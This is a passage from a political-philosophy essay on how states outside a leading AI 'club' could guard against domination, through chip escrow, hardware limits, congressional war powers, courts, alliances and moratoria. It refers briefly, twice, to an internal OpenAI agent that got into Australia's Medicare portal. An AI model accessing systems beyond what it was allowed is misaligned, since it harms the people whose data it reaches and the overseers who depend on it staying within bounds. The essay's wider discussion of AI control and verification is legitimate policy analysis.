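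Russia's breach was obvious, but the Budapest Memorandum set no penalty for it. American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have suggested that the United States would fight for Ukraine. Ukraine could call for consultations and did so in 2014, but the Russian foreign minister declined to attend. The signatories had also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council, but only if Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there.

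This history is an example of the type-shift problem, since Boris Yeltsin signed the memorandum and Vladimir Putin broke it. Putin also suggested in 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. A club that promised to leave representative states alone could use the same excuse after any disputed election.

Democracies can behave like this too. Belarus had received a similar memorandum, and in 2013 it complained that American sanctions were the economic coercion the United States had promised not to use. The American embassy replied that the memorandum wasn't legally binding and that the sanctions were meant to protect human rights and stop the spread of weapons, not to gain an advantage. The embassy may well have been right about the sanctions, but the United States was judging its own case and Belarus had nobody to appeal to.

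Aschenbrenner suggests that America offer its adversaries noninterference in return for limits on AI. The deal would have much the same structure as the Budapest bargain. A country that accepted would give up engineers, chips and data centres that might take a decade to replace, while America could quickly withdraw its promise.

### Removing the option

A club could try to make interference impossible instead of penalizing it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action taken now that makes a later use of power extremely difficult or impossible. With such a guarantee, nobody would need to find a penalty larger than the gain from interfering. Nobody can control what a future government will want, but the guarantee would leave it unable to interfere even if it wanted to.

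The club could limit the power of its AI in two ways. Developers could build systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks, or systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when their own operators order it. Neither is possible today. Threatening capabilities tend to emerge as systems become more generally capable, so developers would have to remove them deliberately, and nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably refuse a whole class of requests.

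Even if engineers solved both problems, outsiders would still have to be convinced. They would need to know that the systems they had heard of were harmless and that there were no others. Ruling out a secret data centre might mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that experts' assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. The club would also have a legitimate reason to limit inspections, since an inspector who learned how its best models worked might help a rival copy them. The problem may become easier with time, because Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and perhaps help countries make binding commitments.

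The guarantee would cover the AI system but not the inventions it helps produce. A system that would never attack anyone could still help invent a better sensor, which the navy could use to find another country's submarines. If the guarantee covered every invention with a possible military use, the system would have to stop helping with a great deal of ordinary science, and the club would be unlikely to agree to this.

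AI systems also help to build their successors, so a lasting guarantee would require each generation to refuse to work on a successor that lacked it. Even if each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. Patell and Guest also warn that success could be dangerous. A technique for making an AI system's behaviour permanent could prevent developers from correcting goals that turn out to be wrong, and it would work just as well for someone with terrible principles.

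Republican theorists have their own reason to hesitate over a limit that nobody can lift. Suppose that 30 years from now an excluded country were invaded and asked the club to disable the attacker's drones. A club that had permanently given up the ability couldn't help. The best limit would be one that only the people it protects could lift. Andrea had similar control when she gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. She could get them back at 24 hours' notice, which is part of why he didn't dominate her.

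### Software, chips and Congress

Patell and Guest make a number of concrete proposals based on these ideas. Six of them differ considerably in who can lift, see and trigger them.

| Limit | Who can lift it | Can outsiders see that it holds? | Can outsiders trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The developer or its government | They can see the text but not every system | No |
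| Limits built into chips | Whoever controls the chips and designs the next ones | Perhaps, with inspections | Only if they hold some of the controls |
| Stronger congressional war powers | Congress, or a president who reinterprets the law | They can see the law but not covert action | No |
| Chips held abroad | The club, if it can replace them or take them back | Mostly | The host country can |
| Weapons that can only defend | The club, if it can alter or replace them | Only with intrusive inspections | There is nothing to trigger |
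| Automatic loss of assets after a first strike | The club, if it keeps an override | Only with intrusive inspections | Possibly |

The United States has already promised, in the UN Charter and elsewhere, to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest that developers write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want an AI system to behave. The government could then require an audit whenever anyone removed the principle from a system, and limit access to the altered versions to a few people. This would create some friction and perhaps some embarrassment, which Patell and Guest count as a small tied-hands cost.

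But whoever can write the principle into the document can also remove it. Outsiders could read the published text and still learn little about what a company or an army ran internally. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was internal. The word "sovereignty" may also cover too little. A model that refused to sabotage a foreign hospital might still help its owner draft a notice ending the hospital's contract.

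Limits in hardware could be harder to remove than limits in a document. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes chips that could report their location, chips that would need a licence to keep running, and chips that would not connect to large clusters. Patell and Guest are interested in a more flexible version that could stop a chip from being used to give AI systems particular capabilities, though its designers think it may take several years to develop.

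Most of these ideas began as ways to control other people's chips. The proposed Chip Security Act, for example, would require American-made advanced chips to verify their location, to stop smugglers from diverting them. Used this way, the technology would give the club more power over outsiders, who might need a foreign licence to keep running a data centre they had paid for. It would limit the club only if the club's own chips carried the same controls and someone outside the club held part of the key. If an excluded country had to approve the renewal of the club's licences every six months, it would have a real check on the club. The club would presumably resist this arrangement, and even if it agreed, it would still design the next generation of chips.

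The most familiar proposal is to make it harder for a US president to attack another country. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that air strikes in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit didn't apply. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would at least require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state.

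Patell and Guest note that AI-enabled attacks could easily fall outside a law on combat operations. A 2014 bill would have covered operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. It might also be a covert action, which a president can sometimes disclose to only eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest would tighten these exceptions, but none of the reform bills they discuss has passed.

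A stronger Congress could refuse, investigate and ultimately remove the president, but it would limit the United States as a country much less. Members of Congress answer to American voters, so an excluded people would be safe only while most of those voters opposed attacking it. Each member state would also need its own law, because a cautious American Congress would do little to protect outsiders if another member had the same weapons and a compliant parliament.

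Patell and Guest also propose appointing military and political leaders who have a record of respecting sovereignty. That might reassure a rival, and it would probably be good policy, but it would not end domination, because other states would still depend on those leaders' goodwill.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

The remaining proposals are more speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

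In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Medieval kings did something similar when they sent their sons to live at a rival's court. The United States could deposit money, but it might wait until it had its money back and then attack. Computer chips would work better, because their owner can use them remotely while they are in escrow. A large share of America's AI chips could sit in a country it had little control over. American companies would run their models on them as usual, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise not to dominate others.

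This is a reducible cost, so it holds the United States to its word if the chips are worth more than what it could gain by breaking it. The power-shift problem makes their value hard to set. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. They also worry that a country strong enough to dominate others could take its deposit back by force. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike two places at once.

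Russia's recent history gives some idea of how well a deposit might work. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments quickly froze about $300 billion of the reserves its central bank held abroad. Nobody had designed the reserves as a deposit against aggression, and Putin may not have expected to lose the use of them, which suggests that the host should announce the penalty in advance. He may also have expected the loss and decided that taking Ukraine was worth it.

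Escrow improves on the other proposals in who can trigger it, because a government outside the club would control chips the club needed. But only the host government would have that control. If Switzerland held the chips and the club cut off the software Uruguay's hospitals used, Uruguay would have to rely on the Swiss to act. They might not if they cared too little or rented their own hospital software from the club. The host might also misuse its position by threatening to seize the chips over a trade dispute. Splitting the chips among several hosts would lower both risks. Club members could also hold one another's chips, but then outsiders would depend on one member's willingness to punish another on their behalf.

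A deposit can be temporary. Patell and Guest describe a version that the United States would recover at a fixed time after reaching some AI milestone. That would give rivals a period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up. It might be enough for a country likely to catch up, since the domination would end when the lead did. Small countries that will never have frontier AI of their own would need something more permanent.

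Active shields are weapons that can only defend. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in 1986, noting that most weapons built for defence had also been useful for attack. A shield would sense its surroundings and fire only if somebody had attacked its owner. Building restraints into weapons isn't entirely new. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, though those locks restrain individual officers and not the state.

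Shields would reassure no one unless outsiders could confirm that the weapons were what the club said they were. The club would also need to have few other weapons and no way to rebuild them secretly. The hardest part is deciding what counts as an attack, because both the owner and its enemies would have reasons to fool the weapon. Patell and Guest think a simpler rule might be more reliable. For example, a missile that disabled itself over a particular country's territory would need to track only its own location.

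A limit like this is attractive for weak countries because it applies without anyone having to trigger it. But it would protect them only against missiles. A club that had only shields could still withhold chips, read diplomatic messages and switch off rented models. It might even do so more freely, because good shields would protect it from retaliation, and outsiders' ability to retaliate has sometimes restrained great powers.

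The last proposal is an automatic penalty. If sensors detected that the United States had launched a first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy some important US assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. The penalty could be permanent or wear off over time. A false alarm would be disastrous, so the United States would surely want an override, but that would let it escape the penalty. It could also escape more slowly by building new data centres without the mechanism, although this would be expensive and others might notice.

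Patell and Guest find a precedent in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Under a Security Council resolution, any country in the deal could formally complain that Iran was seriously breaking it. UN sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends couldn't stop the sanctions from returning. This worked as intended in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany complained and the sanctions returned despite objections from Russia and China.

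The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear agreement is close to what an excluded people would want. The party under restraint couldn't lift the penalty, everyone knew the terms, and a single complaint was enough to start the countdown to renewed sanctions. But only the powerful countries could start that process, and the penalty fell on Iran. When the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, it faced no equivalent process. Iran could respond only by ceasing to keep its own commitments.

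## Checks that excluded peoples could hold

Iran couldn't punish the United States for leaving the nuclear agreement, and most countries outside an AI club would be weaker than Iran. In his 2010 article, Pettit recommends that states build international agencies and that weaker states also form alliances, because he doesn't think agencies alone would protect them.

### Agencies and alliances

Pettit hopes that states which meet regularly, in agencies with settled procedures, will come to accept a common set of reasons. A strong state that wants something then has to argue for it using those reasons. Suppose an agency has long accepted safety, but not commercial rivalry, as a reason for restricting chip sales. If the club asks it to approve a ban on sales to an excluded country, the club has to show that the country's laboratories are unsafe. If the club's own laboratories have the same faults,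 other governments will notice, and the club must either restrict itself or admit that safety wasn't its reason.

A government that doesn't mind looking unreasonable can ignore these checks. Pettit's example is the American response to a ruling by the International Court of Justice. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had mines laid in the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued in 1984. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument and stopped taking part. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and owed it compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to give the Contras $100 million. The United States rejected the ruling and, when Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance,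 vetoed the resolution.

The court seems to have done all it could. It heard the evidence, applied widely accepted rules and reached a clear, legally binding decision. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3. But in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which needed American aid, dropped the claim for compensation, as American officials had urged. A weak country may win in court and still depend too much on the losing country to collect compensation.

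Pettit's alliances would add the missing pressure. If most of Latin America had been ready to close its ports and markets to American companies until Washington obeyed the court, the ruling might have had more effect. But alliances also need agencies to provide shared rules, because without them an alliance of weak states is just another bloc that wants its own way. Because Pettit thinks an international agency can itself dominate a people, the allies would also have to keep control of any agency they helped create.

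### Alliances against a growing lead

Pettit, who wasn't writing about AI, could assume that enough weak states together would be strong. A fast-growing lead in AI might make that false. Suppose a club has a strength of 100 and twenty excluded countries have a strength of 8 each, or 160 together. If the club's strength triples every year while theirs doubles, the club overtakes an alliance of all twenty within two years.

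| Year | The club | All twenty excluded countries |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 160 |
| After one year | 300 | 320 |
| After two years | 900 | 640 |
| After three years | 2,700 | 1,280 |

The alliance can deter the club without matching its power, as long as the club would lose more by interfering than it would gain. If each of the alliance's twenty members could make the club lose 4 by refusing to trade, the total loss from a joint boycott would be 80. A club that stood to gain 50 by bullying one country would then do better to leave it alone. But if AI let the club make most of what it now imports, the loss might fall to 1 per country. The total would then be only 20, which is too little to deter the club.

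Experts disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a large lead. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect it to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make a perfect missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence planned them. Others think spies would soon steal any advantage. If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed outsiders could still check the worst things a club could do. But that check would not help much against a withdrawn hospital contract, because no government would start a nuclear war over one. A small country that relied on a nuclear-armed ally would also be at the ally's mercy.

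The club could also split the alliance. *Republican International Relations* (Wood 2015) describes how large companies set small countries against each other in "bidding wars", in which each country offers better terms than the last and only the company gains. A coalition like the one Amodei proposes could do the same, perhaps unintentionally, because it would admit new countries a few at a time in return for benefits. If twenty countries agreed to hold out for voting rights, the club could offer good chips but no votes to the first five that gave in. The others would then have a weaker alliance and more reason to leave it.

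Trade unions face the same problem and try to solve it by agreeing that nobody will settle until everyone gets the same terms. Excluded countries could try this, but they would need to do it early. If their alliance can hurt the club this year but not in three years, it should use its strength now to win powers that will last.

### Three aims for global institutions

Suppose the alliance succeeds and the club agrees to create a new institution. Ronzoni thinks a republican should want three things from it. It should avoid concentrating too much power. It should bring informal power, which strong parties have without holding any office, under institutional control. And it should help citizens stay active and vigilant. These aims often conflict, and she doesn't think they settle whether the world should keep its system of states, adopt a global constitution or try something else.

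An agency strong enough to control a club would need to inspect data centres, disable chips and employ people who could tell whether a new model was dangerous. It would then have much of the power that made the club worrying. Voters in an excluded country such as Uruguay would also struggle to follow the work of the agency's engineers and object in time. An advisory office would threaten nobody, but it would not reduce the club's power. A regional body might be small enough for citizens to watch closely, but too weak to stop anything.

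Republican thinkers have long disagreed about the right size for a state. Rousseau favoured small states, where citizens could govern themselves, while James Madison wanted a large and varied federation that no single faction could easily control. Ronzoni recommends balancing and sees a modest case for small steps, which people can reverse if they go badly. This is sensible for most institutions but riskier for AI. If the club's lead is growing, a few cautious steps could take up the years in which the club still has a reason to negotiate.

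### A global state or many institutions

Wood thinks republicans have less choice than this. He works out what follows from republicanism without defending it. Because he rejects the alternatives, he concludes that anyone who accepts republicanism must work towards a global state.

One alternative is to make countries so equal in power that each can defend itself. The Scottish writer Andrew Fletcher imagined giving governments forts in mountain passes, which could stop an invader but couldn't invade anyone. Wood replies that a country safe behind its forts could send its tanks and aircraft abroad with less to fear, and that attackers can use much of the research that goes into cyberdefence. Forts also don't protect a country from an embargo. To make countries equal, someone would have to break up the largest ones, which would dominate the people who wanted to keep them whole.

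Another alternative is a league of the kind Immanuel Kant proposed, which countries could join and leave freely and which would never coerce them. Wood argues that even if every country joined such a league and lived up to the most demanding republican principles, those countries would still be unfree, because only domestic politics would hold each one to those principles. If he is right, Amodei's coalition would dominate people even if the whole world joined, since each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

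Wood therefore wants a global state with its own police, which would guarantee every country the same rights and a basic level of wealth, and would let countries contest its decisions. This solves the problem of the league, but the global state would have to be controlled too. If it had an army of drones, it might not fear resistance, and its subjects would have no foreign country to flee to. A club with a decisive lead could also refuse to join, and if it agreed, it could probably write the state's constitution.

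In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald starts from existing institutions. She revives "antipower", a word Pettit used in 1996 and then mostly dropped. In her account, public power is the power that groups create to pursue common goals, and states, large companies and international bodies all have it. Antipower is collective action that resists public power and makes those who hold it take account of the people it affects. Democratic publics are among its strongest sources, but trade unions, campaign groups and even rival lobbies can supply some too.

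Macdonald wants to keep public power because people need it to act together, but she worries that people who help to create a powerful body can end up merely subject to it. Many bodies now exercise public power across borders and many others resist them, and she expects this to continue for the foreseeable future. She therefore favours several overlapping institutions that each strengthen the antipower people already have.

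She is cautious because she thinks nobody can design antipower from nothing. Before people can found an institution, they need a common language, ways to communicate and some sense of what they want as a group. An institution can strengthen these things but can't supply them all. She compares the work to growing something rather than building it. For the same reason, she doubts that outsiders can often impose democracy on a country.

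Macdonald doesn't discuss AI, but antipower against a club is easy to imagine. A hospital association in an excluded country could publicise a threat to its software. Engineers at the supplier could refuse to write the code that would cut the hospitals off, and a regulator in one of the club's smaller members could open an investigation. This would not require a global state, and none of these groups could easily dominate anyone.

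But nothing guarantees that any of these checks would succeed. Macdonald admits that antipower tends to grow where people already have money and organisation, so the peoples who most need it may have the least. It also grows slowly. She assumes that nobody could gather enough information, or be inventive enough, to redesign global power from above. Advanced AI might make such a redesign more feasible, but the club would have the best AI advisers.

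Wood is probably right that only something like a global state could give every people a full guarantee against domination, and Macdonald is right that nobody knows how to build one safely. Her overlapping institutions look more promising, provided at least some of them can stop the club as well as criticise it.

### Votes, inspections, courts and supplies

Outsiders could ask for several specific powers. The real test of each is what it would do if the club stopped cooperating.

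| Power that outsiders hold | If the club follows the rules | If the club ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on deploying new models | They can block a release | They can only protest, unless they also control something the model needs to run |
| Rights of inspection | They can check what the club is building | They learn that the club is hiding something |
| A court with binding remedies | It can restore a service or award compensation | It can use only the assets and permissions it already controls |
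| Control of supplies | They have no need to use it | They can hurt the club once its stocks run out |

The value of a vote depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose a club of 10 states faces 40 excluded ones. If every state has one vote, the outsiders can block any decision, which the club is unlikely to accept. If votes follow computing power and the club has 90 per cent of it, the outsiders have too few votes to block anything. A compromise would be to require a majority in each group, so that 21 of the 40 outsiders could stop a release.

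Even this would protect the outsiders only as a group. If the club wanted to use a model against Uruguay alone, the other 39 might not care. Each people would need its own say, such as a veto over how the club's models run its public services. A vote on deployment would also not cover systems that a company uses only internally, like the agent in the Medicare breach.

Inspectors are worth having, even though they can't stop anything by themselves, because the other checks work much better when outsiders know what the club is doing. If the club refuses to admit inspectors, the refusal is also informative and gives other countries a public reason to act together.

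Making a court's rulings binding does not ensure that states obey them, as the Nicaragua case showed. The World Trade Organization has tried to solve this by letting the winner of a case retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators said it could suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property. The United States kept its restrictions. The permission gave Antigua little leverage because the country is tiny, and a small country has good reasons not to become known for piracy.

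An AI court could be more effective if it held something valuable, such as chips in escrow. It could also hold encrypted copies of the models that excluded countries rent. If the club cut off a country's hospitals from a model without good reason, the court could release its copy, and the hospitals would keep running. That would stop the interference instead of punishing it, although the copy would gradually become outdated.

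Control of supplies is the only one of these powers that some outsiders already have. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within months the United States relaxed some of its own export controls in a deal to restore supplies. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which is far poorer, mines most of the world's cobalt. Other countries might control electricity, undersea cables or sites for data centres.

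But in a contest of this kind, the side that can hold out longer usually wins. Wood makes this point about small countries bargaining with large companies. If the club has 18 months' stock of a metal and a country's hospitals can manage for only two weeks without the club's models, the country will have to give in first. The country would need its own backup systems before its control of supplies gave it much bargaining power. The club might also use AI to find a substitute for the metal.

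Control of supplies can easily become a means of domination. A country with most of the world's cobalt could threaten its neighbours as well as the club. It would be safer if the suppliers agreed to withhold goods only after a court had ruled against the club, on evidence the inspectors had found. The court would then have the force that the judges in Nicaragua's case lacked, and the suppliers would need a better reason to act than their own advantage. This is roughly Pettit's combination of agencies and alliances, and it seems the most realistic way to stop a club that hasn't yet gained a decisive lead.

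### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Powerful states may be more willing to share power while they still fear losing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think both would accept because a guarantee of 20 per cent of all power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

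A sure 20 per cent share of power and a 20 per cent chance of having all of it give the same amount on average. The sure share is better only if each extra bit of power matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a share four times as large is worth twice as much. Having everything is then worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance of it is worth 0.2. A sure 20 per cent is worth about 0.45, more than twice as much. A state with a 20 per cent chance of winning should accept even a sure 4 per cent, because the square root of 0.04 is also 0.2.

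The stronger state also gains from a deal. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it should accept anything above 64 per cent. Together the two states need 68 per cent to do as well as they would in a race, which leaves 32 per cent to divide. This surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least its rival should accept | Left to divide |
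|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

This supports the advice to negotiate early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. They apply the same reasoning within countries. Almost every American might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who come to expect that sort of power will start to resist limits on it.

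MacAskill and Moorhouse call this opportunity a veil of ignorance, a phrase made famous by John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, so that each would have a reason to protect the worst off. The United States and China know much more about their positions than Rawls's people do. Although neither knows which of them will win, both know that Uruguay won't. Uruguay gives up no chance of victory by signing, so it has nothing to bargain with, and the two leading states could divide the whole surplus between themselves.

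Excluded peoples would benefit only if the agreement explicitly covered them. An alliance that controlled important supplies might be able to insist on this while the race was still close. The leaders might also want to protect outsiders as a precaution, since a rule against dominating anyone is harder to get around than a promise to a single defeated rival.

Someone with 20 per cent of the world's wealth would be very rich, but a state with 20 per cent of its power could still be at the mercy of a state with 80 per cent, unless something stopped the larger state from taking the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse want the agreement to be binding and suggest that future technology might help states make credible commitments. They also want governments to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and to keep frontier AI available to many parties. These measures may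 do more for non-domination than the agreement itself, because several countries would then control things the winner needed. Excluded democracies could benefit directly, but peoples under autocratic rule would have to rely on those democracies.

### A ban that covers everyone

A worldwide moratorium would be meant to prevent anyone from gaining the power in the first place. Critics usually object that no state would stop while its rivals continued. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that stopping can be in a state's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

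In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one races, it is sure to win.

| What the two states do | Catastrophe is as bad as winning is good | Catastrophe is three times as bad |
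|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races and its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| This state pauses and its rival races | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and do worse than if both had paused. In the last column, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too, but one that expects the rival to race should still race. Roussel and colleagues find two further possibilities when the states have different abilities. Both may fear catastrophe so much that they pause without needing to trust each other, or the leader may pause while a desperate laggard races to catch up.

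They think the conditions for a stable moratorium are still limited but that growing fear of AI is making one more likely. In one poll they cite, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

They also find that a moratorium becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. Suppose outside checks protected the loser so well that losing was worth 0.5 instead of 0. A joint pause would then be worth 0.75, more than the 0.70 that a state could get by racing alone, even if catastrophe were only as bad as winning was good. A state has less reason to race when it doesn't expect the winner to dominate it. This matters for republicans because limits on a future club could help to prevent the race that would create it.

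The model has only two players because so few countries have the computing power and experts to compete. Everyone else would suffer in a catastrophe but has no move in the game. The model also doesn't specify who would enforce a moratorium on third countries. If the United States and China enforced it, they would become a club of two that forbade frontier AI to everyone else.

Such a club would still be less worrying than one with a general lead, provided that it obeyed its own ban. Its members would need to find and stop large data centres, but they wouldn't need to outthink everyone else. Outsiders could inspect the members under the same rules the members applied to others. However, the members would keep their armies, their control of chips and whatever lead they had when the ban began.

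Who could end the moratorium would matter just as much. The Future of Life Institute makes public support a condition for lifting it, but doesn't specify which public has to agree. If American and Chinese leaders could lift the moratorium whenever they chose, other peoples would be safe from superintelligence only with those leaders' permission. The decision could instead belong to an international agency with excluded states among its members, and several countries could share control of the means of enforcement. This agency would be a much smaller undertaking than Wood's global state, but it would face Ronzoni's problem of controlling great power without accumulating too much of it.

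### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments had begun to discuss some of these matters by the end of 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Axios had reported in September that the two countries were setting up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

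These talks could do a lot of good. If the two countries are rivals who would pause if they trusted each other, they need a way to explain an accident quickly. But a dialogue between the two strongest AI powers excludes everyone else, and an unwritten promise is even easier to withdraw than the Budapest Memorandum. An excluded country could not quote it, inspect anything under it or take anyone to court over it.

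Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

Disclosure would help countries like Australia, which had to wait three months to learn of a breach. Independent checks could amount to a right of inspection if excluded countries helped choose the inspectors. The main principle helps them less because it doesn't settle which humans should be in control, so a club could keep its AI under perfect human control and still dominate the rest of the world.

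The G20 is also an awkward place to protect outsiders. The African Union's single seat represents 55 countries, but Uruguay and most other small countries outside Africa and the European Union have no seat. Even a member's participation can depend on the host. In November 2025, Trump said he would not invite South Africa, a founding member, to the 2026 summit. The group also can't enforce its decisions, so the compact would need the backing of other institutions to stop anybody.

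Excluded states have a stronger formal position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The talks work by consensus, so a small country can block a text, but it can't get one that the United States or Russia rejects.
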